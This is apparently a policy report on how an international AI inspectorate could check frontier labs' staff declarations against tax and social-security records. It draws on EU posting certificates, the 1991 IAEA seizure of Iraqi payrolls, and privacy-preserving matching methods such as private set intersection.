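A1 certificates can show a verifier workers who are missing from the host country's wage records. If a Paris lab sends 30 engineers to work in a rented building in Prague, they can stay on the French payroll, and Czech wage records may not show them. The A1 certificates would show the Czech insurance office that the engineers were there, which company they worked for and when their stay would end, long before any tax data arrived.

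A missing A1 certificate proves much less. Employers are supposed to tell the insurance office before a posting whenever possible, but offices can issue A1s retroactively, and companies often don't get one for a short business trip.

### When a country has to believe another's certificate

The Court of Justice has ruled on what happens when inspectors in the host country think a certificate is wrong. A-Rosa, a German company, operated two cruise ships on French rivers with about 90 seasonal staff, who worked only in France. The staff had contracts with the company's Swiss branch, and the Swiss insurance office certified that they belonged to the Swiss scheme. French inspectors disagreed and claimed about €2 million in contributions.

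In April 2017 the Court ruled that French officials and courts had to accept the certificates, even if the workers clearly didn't meet the conditions for them. Otherwise two countries could each insist on insuring the same worker. Only the Swiss office could withdraw the certificates. The French authorities had to ask it to reconsider, and could then take the dispute to a committee of national representatives.

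The *Altun* judgment of February 2018 made an exception for fraud. Absa, a Belgian construction company with almost no workers of its own, used Bulgarian subcontractors that posted workers to Belgium with Bulgarian certificates. A judicial inquiry in Bulgaria found that the subcontractors did no significant business there, so they weren't entitled to post anyone. In November 2012 the Belgian authorities sent the Bulgarian insurance office a reasoned request to review or withdraw the certificates. The office ignored the evidence and replied about five months later that the conditions had been met when it issued the certificates.

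The Court held that a judge in the host country could disregard a certificate in such a case, but only if:

- investigators had evidence that someone obtained it by fraud
- the issuing office had received that evidence and failed to take it into account within a reasonable time
- the accused had a fair chance to answer
- the judge found both that the conditions weren't met and that the accused intended to get around them

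In 2020, in a case about the Spanish airline Vueling and its staff at a Paris airport, the Court added that a judge can't find fraud before the issuing office has had the chance to review the evidence.

An AI agreement would have to choose its own rule for disputed declarations. Suppose a government certifies that 40 of its engineers at a foreign data centre work for a telecoms company, but inspectors believe they work for an undeclared AI lab. Under the *A-Rosa* rule, the certificate would stand until that government withdrew it, which a government running a secret project would not do. The *Altun* rule is better, but waiting for the issuing government to respond could give the engineers months to finish their work. The agreement could set a two-week deadline for that response and let inspectors interview the engineers in the meantime.

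The Court has at least limited the certificates' effect to social insurance. In a case about foreign workers at a French nuclear construction site, also in 2020, it ruled that they don't bind other countries on labour law. An A1 therefore wouldn't stop a European inspector from concluding that its holder really worked for someone else.

### Bilateral agreements

Countries outside the EU avoid double contributions through bilateral social security agreements. The United States has agreements with about 30 countries, beginning with Italy in 1978 and now including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. China has about a dozen, including agreements with Germany, South Korea, Japan, Canada and Switzerland. Many of China's agreements exempt posted workers only from pension contributions, or from pension and unemployment contributions, so foreign staff still have to join its other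 schemes.

Under these agreements, a certificate of coverage shows the host country that a person working there remains insured at home. The American agreements usually allow postings of up to five years, as does China's agreement with Japan, while China's agreement with Germany sets an initial limit of 48 months. The Social Security Administration issues the certificates in the United States, and a centre under the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issues them in China.

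Suppose a Californian lab sends a researcher to its Tokyo office for three years from April 2027. To get a certificate for her, the lab has to give the Social Security Administration her name, date and place of birth, citizenship and Social Security number, and say when and in which country it hired her. It also has to give the employer's name and address in both countries, and the dates of her transfer and expected return. The lab can then show the certificate in Japan to avoid paying into the Japanese pension scheme.

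The hiring date is useful because neither a W-2 nor Form 941 contains it. A certificate request also gives the government advance notice that a researcher is leaving the country, whereas her next W-2 might look as if she had never left California. But the certificate describes only the plan, so if she moved to a different lab in Tokyo after six months, it would be wrong until somebody reported the change.

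| | EU wage exchange | A1 certificate | US certificate of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appears | People paid in one EU country who live in another | People who work outside the country that insures them | Workers temporarily sent abroad under an agreement |
| Employer | Yes, if in the tax file | Yes | Yes |
| Dates | Tax year, and days worked if available | Start and expected end | Start and expected end |
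| Pay | Yes | No | No |
| Occupation | No | No | No |
| Usual timing | Months or years later | Around the start of the work | Around the start of the posting |

### Whom the certificates miss

Most staff at a foreign office never need a certificate. If the Californian lab hired a Japanese researcher in Tokyo, she would join the Japanese scheme, and so would an American who moved there permanently and took a local contract. An employer that wanted to hide a posting could end a researcher's contract at home and have a foreign subsidiary hire her. She would appear in the subsidiary's wage reports, but the host country would have nothing to show that she had come from the lab.

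The United States and China have no social security agreement, so nobody travelling between them gets a certificate of coverage. If an American lab sent an American employee to Beijing, it would generally have to pay contributions in both countries. Each government would have a record of her, but neither would share it with the other. An American hired directly by a Chinese lab would normally appear only in the Chinese records. Lieber would have been missed for the same reason, since Wuhan University of Technology hired him itself and Harvard never posted him there.

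A social security agreement between China and the United States would help a verifier only a little, because it would miss people hired locally. It might be politically easier than an exchange of staff lists, though, since it would save companies on both sides money. The two countries could negotiate one for ordinary business reasons and learn to handle each other's forms before trying anything more sensitive.

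### Why employers apply, and what the data are for

Employers apply for certificates because they save money. If a German company posts an engineer earning $200,000 to the United States without a certificate, she and the company together owe about $28,700 a year in American contributions at 2026 rates, mostly towards an American pension that she might never claim. With a certificate, they pay nothing to the American schemes. She also keeps an unbroken insurance record in Germany, so she has a reason to check that the dates are right.

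An AI register would offer researchers no such benefit. Companies would have to declare their staff under threat of a penalty, but a researcher left off the register would lose nothing by keeping quiet. Governments could change this by giving declared staff something valuable, such as faster work visas when they move between member countries. Researchers would then have a reason to ask why they had been left off.

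The other condition is that the data be used only for a narrow purpose. American agreements generally allow the two insurance offices to use personal data only to carry out the agreement, unless national law requires otherwise. Under the EU directive, an office that asks another for details must state a tax purpose, and other uses normally need the sending country's permission, much as they do under tax treaties. A weapons inspector would have no right to open these files, even if they covered every lab in Europe.

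EU governments have made one exception for a purpose close to arms control. A 2023 amendment to the directive on sharing tax data lets the receiving authority use the data to enforce EU sanctions without asking the sending country. Every member government had to consent to the amendment, so all of them accepted that tax data could serve foreign and security policy. An exception for AI could use the same legal technique, but it would go further because it would have to cover researchers who are not under sanctions.

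The European Commission proposed a rewritten version of the directive on 24 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Recast of the directive on administrative cooperation in the field of taxation* lists it as under deliberation. Governments could amend it to let tax offices pass wage data to a national AI inspectorate, though the amendment would cover only people who live in one EU country and earn their pay in another.

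## Staff records in the hands of weapons inspectors: Iraq in 1991

In September 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took staff records from the Iraqi government in Baghdad. The agency, which checks countries' nuclear activities, was looking for evidence that Iraq had tried to build an atomic bomb. Iraq objected that the inspectors were endangering its scientists and their families. No public evidence links the records to anyone's death, but later killings of scientists in Iran make the objection hard to dismiss.

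### How the inspectors got the files

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and lent the IAEA weapons experts, whom the agency mostly lacked. Thorne (1992), who led the fifth nuclear inspection, describes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* how the first teams found bombed buildings, burned records and, after a car chase, nearly a hundred lorries loaded with equipment for enriching uranium.

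David Kay, an American political scientist on the IAEA's staff, led the sixth inspection, with a team of 44. They went to two buildings in central Baghdad that Iraq had secretly used for weapons work. A senior Pentagon official said in the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) that a recent defector had told the Americans which building and room held the documents.

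The team started on 23 September before the staff had arrived. Iraqi officials took back some of the documents it found, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. The next day the inspectors found more and refused to hand them over, so armed guards kept them in the car park until 28 September. The inspectors slept in a bus and six cars while Kay gave live interviews to CNN by satellite phone.

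### What the records were

The inspectors and the Iraqis described the staff records differently. Thorne lists "organization charts and payrolls" among the seized documents. But Iraq's letter of 24 September to the Security Council accused the team of exceeding its mandate by photocopying the personal files of industrial and metallurgical staff, according to the library summary of the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 September 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1991). In December, Iraq's ambassador to the IAEA wrote that Kay had insisted on taking the staff's personal files, which contained private data on them and their families. The IAEA circulated his complaint as *Letter of 5 December 1991 to the Director General* (1992).

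The payrolls and the personal files may have been separate papers, or the two sides may have been describing the same ones. Neither side said how many people the records covered.

Thorne writes that the charts and payrolls showed the programme to be large, well organised and well funded. They did not prove its purpose, but a progress report on the design of a bomb did, describing calculations for an implosion and work on the firing system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Dogged Nuclear Inspectors in Global Spotlight*, Kay told reporters from the car park that the documents also identified the senior people running the programme.

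The payrolls may have improved estimates of the programme's size. During the stand-off, American officials and private experts put it at 10,000 or more scientists, technicians and other workers. In October, Kay told the Senate that it had about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Neither account explains the basis for its figures, so the higher one could equally have come from defectors or interviews.

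According to a 1995 IAEA report, the seized papers also had a gap from June 1990 to June 1991, and Iraq later gave inspectors a progress report on the bomb project for that period. If the staff records stopped in June 1990 too, they left out anyone who joined the project after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

### Iraq's objection

Iraq's foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, made the most serious accusation on 2 October, in a letter available in Spanish as the United Nations' *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991). He wrote that Kay had demanded details of the private and family lives of staff at state companies and nuclear organisations, and the names of everyone who had worked on certain scientific reports. He claimed Kay wanted this information to start a campaign of terror against the staff and their families and put their lives in danger. He also accused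 inspectors of photographing the number plates of employees' cars, reading their letters and opening briefcases that held family photographs and medicine.

Hussein wrote that collecting these details served the aims of American intelligence, which he said Kay worked for. Iraq also had reason to fear other attackers. In a Paris hotel in June 1980, someone killed Yahya El Mashad, an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme. In March 1990 a gunman in Brussels shot dead Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer who was designing a giant gun for Iraq. Many people suspect Israel of both killings, though nobody has proved it.

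The UN saw a similar danger to its own inspectors. The Los Angeles Times reported that most of them had not been named publicly, to protect them from terrorists. Iraq's staff, by contrast, had no say in who would learn their names.

Iraq also had a motive to exaggerate the danger to its staff, since the files were evidence against it. Hussein suggested in the same letter that inspectors might have planted some of the documents. Later that month, according to a United Nations report on the seventh inspection, Iraq confirmed in writing that the documents were valid. That refuted the suggestion of planted evidence but had no bearing on whether the staff were in danger.

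The IAEA did not really answer the charge about the personal files in that exchange. Iraq's ambassador had raised it in a letter protesting an award the agency had given Kay. Hans Blix, the agency's head, replied in two short paragraphs, saying that Kay deserved the award and promising to circulate the letter.

### Why inspectors wanted names

Inspectors could blow up buildings and crush equipment, but Iraq would still have the people who knew how to replace them. Kay told the Senate that the know-how "remains firmly in the hands of the Iraqi personnel" who had run the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq*. American officials feared that Iraq could bring these people back together as soon as inspections and trade sanctions ended. With a list of names, inspectors could check every year where the scientists worked. If forty metallurgists left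 their universities for the same new institute, inspectors would have a reason to visit it.

Inspectors can also use names to decide whom to interview. In *Interview with David Kay* (Kay and Sutterlin 2000), Kay recalled that Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the programme's scientific leader, once volunteered a full technical account of how Iraq would have built a bomb if it had wanted to. Kay thought that only someone who had done the work could have known so much. Iraqi officials soon told their scientists to speak only Arabic and let official interpreters translate.

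Interviews can be dangerous for people who help inspectors. During an earlier inspection, an Iraqi base commander let Kay's team climb a water tower, from which they saw the lorries leaving with the enrichment equipment. Kay had heard that the authorities shot the commander the next day, and he believed the man hadn't known what was on his base.

In December 2002, Blix, who by then ran UNSCOM's successor, gave Iraq two weeks to list the scientists in its weapons programmes, Dawn reported. His spokesman in Baghdad asked for everyone "from the top to the level of scientist and engineer", which according to Dawn might mean thousands of people. This personnel declaration was much like the one an AI agreement would need, and the UN had older records to compare it with.

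Blix reported to the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had named about 400 people for its chemical, biological and missile programmes and then added about 80 more. UNSCOM had collected more than 3,500 names for the same programmes in the 1990s, from interviews, documents and other sources.

The comparison exposed a list that was far too short, but it didn't uncover a resumed programme. Kay ran the American search for banned weapons after the invasion in March 2003 and found no stockpiles. Many of the missing people had presumably retired, died or moved to ordinary jobs. An AI verifier who found a similar gap would have to trace the missing people before concluding that a secret lab employed them.

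### How the stand-off ended

Iraq gave way after four days of pressure, including a joint statement by the foreign ministers of the Security Council's five permanent members. Kay and Iraqi officials signed an agreement on how to inventory everything the team was taking. Soldiers withdrew shortly before 1 a.m. on 28 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors*. The inspectors kept the documents and promised Iraq copies of the papers and videotapes, along with a list of what was on each roll of film.

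The inspectors left with 25,000 pages, 19 hours of videotape and more than 700 rolls of film. The Los Angeles Times later reported 45,000 pages in its article on Kay's Senate testimony.

The inventory showed Iraq which documents the inspectors had, but not who would read them. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM, said the UN didn't intend to publish them. His policy was to give the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq only to governments that asked. Press reports of the agreement mention no equivalent rule for the names of Iraqi staff.

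### Where the information went

Iraq suspected that the inspectors were working for Washington, and the stand-off provided some evidence of this. For the first two days in the car park, the inspectors described the documents to the US State Department by satellite phone. When UN officials in New York found out, they ordered the inspectors to stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Concedes Inspectors Relayed Iraqi Nuclear Data to Washington* (1991). Ekeus said such briefings might be understandable but were "not the procedure". The UN later apologised, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, called Kay a CIA agent, which Kay denied.

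Kay's account, given nine years later, shows that the phone calls were only part of a larger exchange. After inspections he went to a classified American and British facility in Bahrain, where intelligence officers debriefed him. Ekeus had told him to go because UNSCOM depended on those governments for information. Kay also thought that analysts who had only satellite photos, intercepts and defectors got a distorted picture of Iraq, and that if inspectors corrected it, the next tip would be better. When the interviewer, James Sutterlin, suggested that the findings naturally went back to national governments, Kay agreed that they did, "as well as to the IAEA and UNSCOM".

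Kay didn't say whether he discussed the personal files in Bahrain, so his account doesn't prove that American or British intelligence got them. But a government in Iraq's position would have been foolish to assume they hadn't, because 27 of Kay's 44 inspectors were American, and many of the weapons experts came from national laboratories and would return to them.

The arrangement may have become worse after Kay left. American intelligence services hid agents and listening equipment in UN inspection teams for three years without the UN agency's knowledge, according to a 1999 Washington Post report that the Institute for Public Accuracy quotes.

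An AI inspectorate would face the same dependence. Few people can judge what a frontier lab is doing, and most of them work for the labs or their governments, so inspectors would probably come from rivals of the companies they inspect. Standing inspectorates have confidentiality rules that can forbid an inspector to pass on a staff list, but she will still remember who the best researchers are. The longer version of the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues doesn't try to prevent this flow of information, because it sends all the data to both American and Chinese verification efforts.

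*David Kay, Hans Blix question U.S. detention of a dozen Iraqi scientists*, in the Northern Nevada Business Weekly, reports that American forces were still holding the scientists without charge seventeen months after Saddam Hussein's government fell. The Americans could have found these people without the 1991 files, since some were well known. Amer al-Saadi, for example, had dealt with UN inspectors as a senior Iraqi official.

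### Killings of scientists in Iran

Attackers killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012, most of them with bombs attached to or placed near their cars. In November 2020 gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments considered the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which didn't officially accept responsibility. In June 2025 Israel openly killed scientists during its air attack on Iran. Israel's ambassador to France said at least 14 were killed.

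Iran has accused the IAEA of helping the killers of its nuclear staff. In January 2012, days after a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at the Natanz enrichment plant, an Iranian diplomat told the Security Council that Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. The diplomat suspected that the attackers had used the agency's interviews and the UN's sanctions lists to choose their targets. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that the agency had given Israel the names of several scientists who were later killed, citing documents that Iran said its agents had taken from Israel.

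The claim about sanctions lists has some support, because the Security Council published names. In 2007 it added Fakhrizadeh and another scientist, Fereydoon Abbasi, to its sanctions list, with short descriptions of their work. The entry for Fakhrizadeh noted that the IAEA had asked to interview him and that Iran had refused. Abbasi survived a car bomb in 2010 and died in the Israeli attack of June 2025. But the four scientists who died between 2010 and 2012 weren't on the UN's lists, so whoever killed them must have had another source for their names.

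The claim that the IAEA secretly passed on names has much less support. Ahmadi Roshan's meeting with inspectors would show only that they knew who he was, and no independent investigator has publicly confirmed the 2025 reports in Iranian media. Israel also had its own sources inside Iran. In 2018 its agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu named Fakhrizadeh when he presented the documents on television.

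The accusation still affected inspections. After the June 2025 attacks, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until it had guarantees for the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. An AI inspectorate could lose access in the same way if someone killed a researcher whose name it held, even if the killers had found the name in a public source such as a conference programme.

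## What the cases share, and four ways to give a verifier access

Tax and social security offices routinely exchange records, but nearly always with their foreign counterparts, and nearly always to collect tax or decide who insures a worker. An AI inspectorate would be a new kind of recipient with a new purpose. It could use employers' existing filings in four ways, which differ mainly in how much payroll data leaves the office that holds it.

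### The cases side by side

| Case | Data held | Who may receive them | Permitted use | Incentive to comply | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wage reports | Worker, employer, pay; rarely occupation | Agencies that fit an exception; anyone the taxpayer names | Tax, benefits and other listed purposes | Penalties; the tax deduction for wages | Wages under names that North Korean workers had stolen or borrowed |
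| Lieber's own tax filings | Foreign pay and accounts, if he declared them | IRS; prosecutors in tax cases | Tax | Criminal penalties | He left out his pay from Wuhan |
| IRS addresses for ICE | Last known address | Staff personally working on a criminal case | That case | An agreement between two agencies of one government | The IRS released addresses in bulk without proper checks |
| Chinese company register and tax returns | Insured headcount (public); names and monthly pay (secret) | Anyone for the headcount; Chinese state bodies for the returns | Supervising companies; tax and insurance | Penalties; workers need local benefits | 18 insured people at two DeepSeek companies, against 139 research staff |
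| Requests under tax treaties | Whatever the tax office holds or can obtain | The partner's tax office | Tax; other uses with permission | Each country wants answers to its own requests | Late or missing permission for other uses |
| FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard | Bank balances and investment income | Tax office of the country of citizenship or residence | Tax | 30% charge; blacklisting | Money that moved into property; Bulgaria's data leak |
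| EU wage exchange | Employer, pay, days worked | Tax office where the worker lives | Tax; since 2023, EU sanctions | Extra tax at little cost | Records that arrive years late or match nobody |
| A1 and other insurance certificates | Employer, dates, place of work | Host country's insurance office | Social insurance | The employer saves contributions | Fraudulent Bulgarian certificates |
| Iraq, 1991 | Payrolls, organisation charts, personal files | UN and IAEA inspectors | Disarmament | Sanctions and the threat of force | Inspectors described the documents to Washington |

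In most of these cases, an employer or bank reports to an office in its own country. That office may pass the record to a similar office abroad, which uses it for much the same purpose.

The exceptions fall short of what a verifier needs. Some governments have used exchanged tax data to fight crime or enforce sanctions, but the recipients were national authorities. International inspectors got staff records in Iraq, but they took them from the weapons programme's buildings, under a Security Council mandate that followed a war. No tax or social insurance office appears ever to have given its wage records to an international arms inspectorate.

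Most of the incentives in the table are financial, and an AI staff register would have none of its own. All four designs below therefore start from wage reports that employers already have to file.

### One lab under four designs

Suppose an invented lab declares 900 people who worked on frontier AI in one quarter. Its wage reports for that quarter list 1,000 people, and 870 people are on both lists. The lab has therefore declared 30 people it didn't pay, and it paid 130 people it didn't declare. Each design would tell the verifier something different about them:

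| Design | The 30 declared but unpaid | The 130 paid but undeclared | New names the verifier receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Automatic reporting by employers | Identifies all of them | Names and pay | 130 |
| 2. Named requests to tax offices | Identifies those it asks about | Nothing | None |
| 3. Consent by declared staff | Identifies them if they all sign | Nothing | None |
| 4. Matching | Identifies all of them | The number only | None at first, then a sample |

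### Design 1: automatic reporting by employers

Under a staff version of the Common Reporting Standard, tax offices would send the verifier the wage reports of every frontier lab each quarter. This design would produce the most evidence of the four. If 40 researchers left three labs in the same quarter and joined one small company, the verifier would see the move at once, as long as the system also included the small company's reports. If the agreement covered only known labs, the 40 would no longer appear in the reports the verifier received.

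The design also needs the most new law. Congress would have to add an exception to section 6103, China would have to approve the transfer, and EU members would have to convince the Court of Justice that arms inspectors need wage records even for lab staff who don't work on AI, such as cooks.

The risk to individuals is also the highest, because one database would hold the name, employer and pay of everyone at every frontier lab, and a single breach could expose it all. An agreement could leave out pay, but then the verifier would lose its best clue to who does research.

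### Design 2: named requests through tax offices

The verifier could ask national tax offices about particular people instead of receiving whole payrolls. This suits an inspector who already has a lead. If a whistleblower reports that 12 engineers have left a declared lab to work on a secret project, 12 requests could show who has paid them since. Requests can't reveal the 130, because the inspector doesn't know their names.

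The procedure exists, but countries would have to remove the requirement that requests have a tax purpose. It might be easier to write a separate agreement that copies the request forms and deadlines and names a national AI office to handle requests. Each country's secrecy law would still need an exception.

A named request would expose few people, but it would expose them to the government that has power over them. From a request about 12 engineers, that government would learn whom the inspectors suspect, and a short list could lead it to the whistleblower. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let officials disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but a named request could reveal it by accident. The verifier could hide the 12 among a few hundred routine requests, but it would then be looking into several hundred people it has no reason to suspect.

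### Design 3: consent by declared staff

This design needs the least legislation, because American, British and German tax secrecy laws already allow disclosure by consent. Two labs could try it next year without a treaty. It would be harder across the EU, where data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely refuse a request from their employer. A European lab would probably need a legal basis other than consent.

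Signed releases would settle most questions about the 30 and also reveal any second employer in the same country. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists a ban on parallel jobs among the controls that a state might place on key staff and then have to prove to others. Wage records are one of the few ways to check such a ban. The paper considers controls on staff extremely difficult to verify in general, because a government can always influence people by means it doesn't report, such as threats.

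The risk to individuals is low unless they refuse to sign. If 45 of the 900 refuse, their names become a list of suspects. The agreement could let people who refuse choose an interview instead.

### Design 4: matching

In the fourth design, the payroll records stay in the tax office. The verifier sends the office the declaration. The office compares it with the lab's wage reports, then tells the verifier which 870 people matched and how many others the lab paid.

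A match is still a disclosure, because it confirms where a named person works. The United States would need either a new exception or signatures from the lab and its 900 declared staff. The exception could be narrow, because the office would confirm only what the lab had already declared. With signatures, Congress might not have to act, but the IRS would have to agree to run the comparison, and a court might find that the reply revealed something about the 130 people who had never signed.

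The weaknesses of this version are that the verifier has to trust the office's answer and that the office sees the verifier's list. Sharing the list doesn't matter when it is a declaration the government already has. But an inspector may want to check her own list, such as 60 conference authors who have suddenly stopped publishing, without telling the government whom she is looking for.

### How private set intersection works

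Private set intersection is a cryptographic method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest of either list. Each side scrambles identity numbers with its own secret key. The method depends on the scrambling giving the same result whichever key is applied first.

For example, suppose a researcher's identity number is 2, the verifier's key is 3 and the tax office's key is 5, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The verifier raises 2 to the power of 3 and gets 8. The office raises 8 to the power of 5 and gets 32,768, which leaves 16. In the other order, 2 to the power of 5 is 32, which leaves 9, and 9 to the power of 3 is 729, which also leaves 16. Identity number 3 would give 12 in either order. Real systems use enormous numbers, and nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to work back from the result to the key.

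For the invented lab, the steps would be:

1. The verifier scrambles its 900 identity numbers with its own key and sends them to the tax office.
2. The office scrambles them again with its key and returns them in the same order. It also sends the 1,000 numbers from the payroll, scrambled once with its key.
3. The verifier scrambles those 1,000 with its own key. Both lists have now been through both keys, so anyone on both lists has the same code on each.

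The verifier finds 870 matching codes and knows which of its entries they belong to. It cannot tell whom the other 130 codes represent. The office learns only that the verifier's list had 900 entries. If the office shuffles the verifier's 900 codes before returning them, the verifier learns how many people matched but not which ones.

The secret keys are essential. Companies often hide identities by replacing each number with a fixed code from a public formula, but a US Social Security number has only nine digits, so a laptop could calculate the codes for all one billion possibilities and identify the people.

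One wrong digit in an identity number produces a completely different code, so a spelling mistake or an outdated number makes a person appear to be missing. A verifier could also abuse the method by submitting all 70,000 attendees of the top AI conferences to find out which of them work at the lab. The tax office would see how long the list is, so the agreement could limit its length and require a log of every comparison.

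### Where governments have used it

In the closest example, researchers in Estonia wanted to know in 2015 whether students who worked during their degrees were less likely to graduate on time. They needed to link about ten million tax records with half a million education records, and the law protected both. *Students and Taxes* (Dan Bogdanov and colleagues, 2016) describes how they did this with secure multi-party computation, a broader family of methods that includes private set intersection. Several computers did the calculation together, and none could read the records.

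Statistical offices have also used private set intersection. According to a 2023 United Nations guide to privacy technologies for official statistics, Statistics Netherlands used it to measure how well an online health service worked, and Statistics Canada used it to measure how much of a population an outside data source covered.

The organisations in these projects cooperated and had no reason to cheat each other. Rival governments would want to inspect the software and probably the computers, and the inspection would take much longer than the comparison itself.

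The small size of the answer would help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the amount of information inspectors receive as something states can negotiate, with a single yes or no as the minimum. The paper's proposal is for tests of AI models and code, but it fits payrolls well. For the invented lab, the verifier would get 900 yes-or-no answers and one total.

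### What the 30 and the 130 could be

The verifier would start with the 30, because it has their names. It would ask the lab for the employer numbers of its subsidiaries and staffing agencies, then repeat the comparison against those employers' wage reports. Suppose this finds 17 of the 30, and that another five have mistyped identity numbers, four left before the quarter began, and three are doctoral students on university grants.

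That leaves one person, who could be anything from a consultant to a false name. An inspector can ask to meet her.

The 130 undeclared employees are harder to check because the verifier knows only how many there are. It could ask the lab how many work in sales, law, catering and other roles, and ask the tax office how many earn more than a typical researcher, though pay alone is a poor guide to someone's job. It could also compare this figure with earlier quarters. If the number rose from 60 in spring to 130 in autumn and the lab had opened no new sales office, the verifier would want an explanation.

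The verifier could then pick some of the 130 codes at random and ask for the names behind them. The tax office would reveal only those names, and it can prove cryptographically that each name belongs to its code. Inspectors would then interview those people.

The number of interviews needed depends on the size of the team the verifier is worried about. Baker and colleagues count 85 core contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff. If a team that large were among the 130, five interviews would have a better than 99% chance of reaching at least one member. For a team of 13, the verifier would need about 20 interviews to have a 90% chance.

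None of this finds a researcher who is on neither list. To find a hidden team at another company, the verifier would have to look for known researchers in many employers' wage reports, much as the Industries of Ideas project does. Hiding the list from the tax office is most useful in this kind of search.

### How chemical and nuclear inspectorates protect declarations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has received sensitive declarations from governments and companies since 1997. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits the OPCW to requesting the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record anything they learn by accident that has no bearing on compliance. Staff may see confidential information only if their job requires it, and they sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they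 leave. A government gets at least 30 days' notice before a new employee gains access to confidential information about its territory.

The classification policy, last revised by OPCW (2017), has three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. The government that supplies the information chooses the level, and the organisation can't lower it without written consent. A government may not use secrecy to conceal a violation. The policy also takes into account harm to any "national of a State Party", so the risk to one researcher would be a valid reason for protecting a staff list.

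Three of the OPCW's rules would be especially useful for staff records:

- Inspectors can leave sensitive documents under lock and key at the facility and read them there. A lab could keep its staff list in the same way.
- As far as possible, the organisation stores information in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility. A verifier could likewise use codes for people and keep the key to the codes elsewhere.
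- The director-general has to investigate when a government alleges a leak, and can waive an employee's immunity from prosecution in serious cases.

Other OPCW rules would be dangerous if an AI agreement copied them unchanged. The organisation routinely sends governments' annual declarations to the other member states, now more than 190, even when the declarations have the highest classification. An AI agreement would have to exclude names from any such sharing. Classification has no time limit unless the government sets one, so an AI agreement would need its own deadline for deleting names. The organisation isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a researcher whose details were leaked could not claim compensation from it.

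The IAEA works under similar rules. Its standard safeguards agreement requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets and generally forbids it to pass on what it learns to any state. Governments can also ask it to examine particularly sensitive design information on their premises instead of taking it away. In the United States, companies that want this must identify the document and give their reasons to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA and decides. A lab could make the same kind of request for its list of senior researchers.

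Rules like these don't guarantee trust. Iran complained to the IAEA that leaks of its confidential information, or unauthorised access to it, had been a "critical challenge" to cooperation for two decades.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is inconsistent on this point. Article IX would keep sensitive details out of reports on researchers as far as possible, but Article X would give the United States and China everything the technical body receives. Scher and colleagues mention a better model, the intelligence agencies' rule that whoever receives a secret needs the source's permission to pass it on. Applying that rule to staff records would require an exception in Article X.

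### Would this be surveillance of researchers?

Article IX would cover people who have worked on restricted topics in the past, so a researcher who left the field at 30 could remain under observation until she retired, even though nobody suspected her of anything. People might also avoid AI safety research if it put their names on the same list. There is a precedent for data being reused, too. Immigrants gave their addresses to the IRS to pay tax, and the addresses reached an agency that nobody had in mind when they were collected.

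Harack and colleagues doubt that monitoring people is worth the effort. They argue that verifiers should concentrate on computers, because advanced AI hardware is comparatively easy to account for and it is extremely difficult to track everyone who might know a fact.

The best reply is that design 4 would add very little to what governments already know. The tax office has the payroll, and the verifier would learn only that declared staff were on it. An agreement could also limit the checks to current employees of large labs and require the answers to be deleted after a year. That reply doesn't work for design 1, which would create a new international file on thousands of people to catch a few. Such a file would be hard to justify when counting chips is so much easier.

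### What could a hostile state do with the list?

A rival government could use a staff list to recruit researchers, threaten their relatives or, at worst, choose whom to kill, as Iran says happened to its nuclear scientists. Many AI researchers' names are already public in papers, but the list would add those who never publish, and they may be the people a lab most wants to hide.

Keeping the names inside the country would reduce this risk. The lab and its tax office could run the comparison themselves while inspectors watched and received only the totals. Baker and colleagues also suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Inspectors from Brazil or Switzerland, for example, could meet the 20 people in the sample and report only whether the lab had described their jobs correctly. Even if the inspectors leaked the names, they would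 expose 20 people instead of 1,000.

Each of these protections makes cheating easier. If the lab holds one list and its own government holds the other, the verifier sees two totals that the lab and the government could have agreed on in advance. The United States and China would have to decide whether they fear exposing their own researchers more than missing the other side's hidden ones. They might share named lists for commercial companies but only totals for companies with military contracts.

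### Can a state falsify its own records?

No design in this group prevents a government from hiding a project by leaving its staff off the payroll before any records are compared. Private set intersection would then compute a correct result from an incomplete list. Harack and colleagues make the general point that it is easy to give a verifier information but difficult to prove that the information is complete.

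The verifier can still make falsification harder. Each month the tax office could give it a short code calculated from the whole payroll file, without revealing the contents. If anyone later changed an entry, the file would no longer produce the same code. Harack and colleagues propose using this technique, called a cryptographic commitment, for data moving between AI chips. Applied to payroll, it would stop a government from rewriting last year's records after an inspector started asking questions, but not from leaving people out in the first place.

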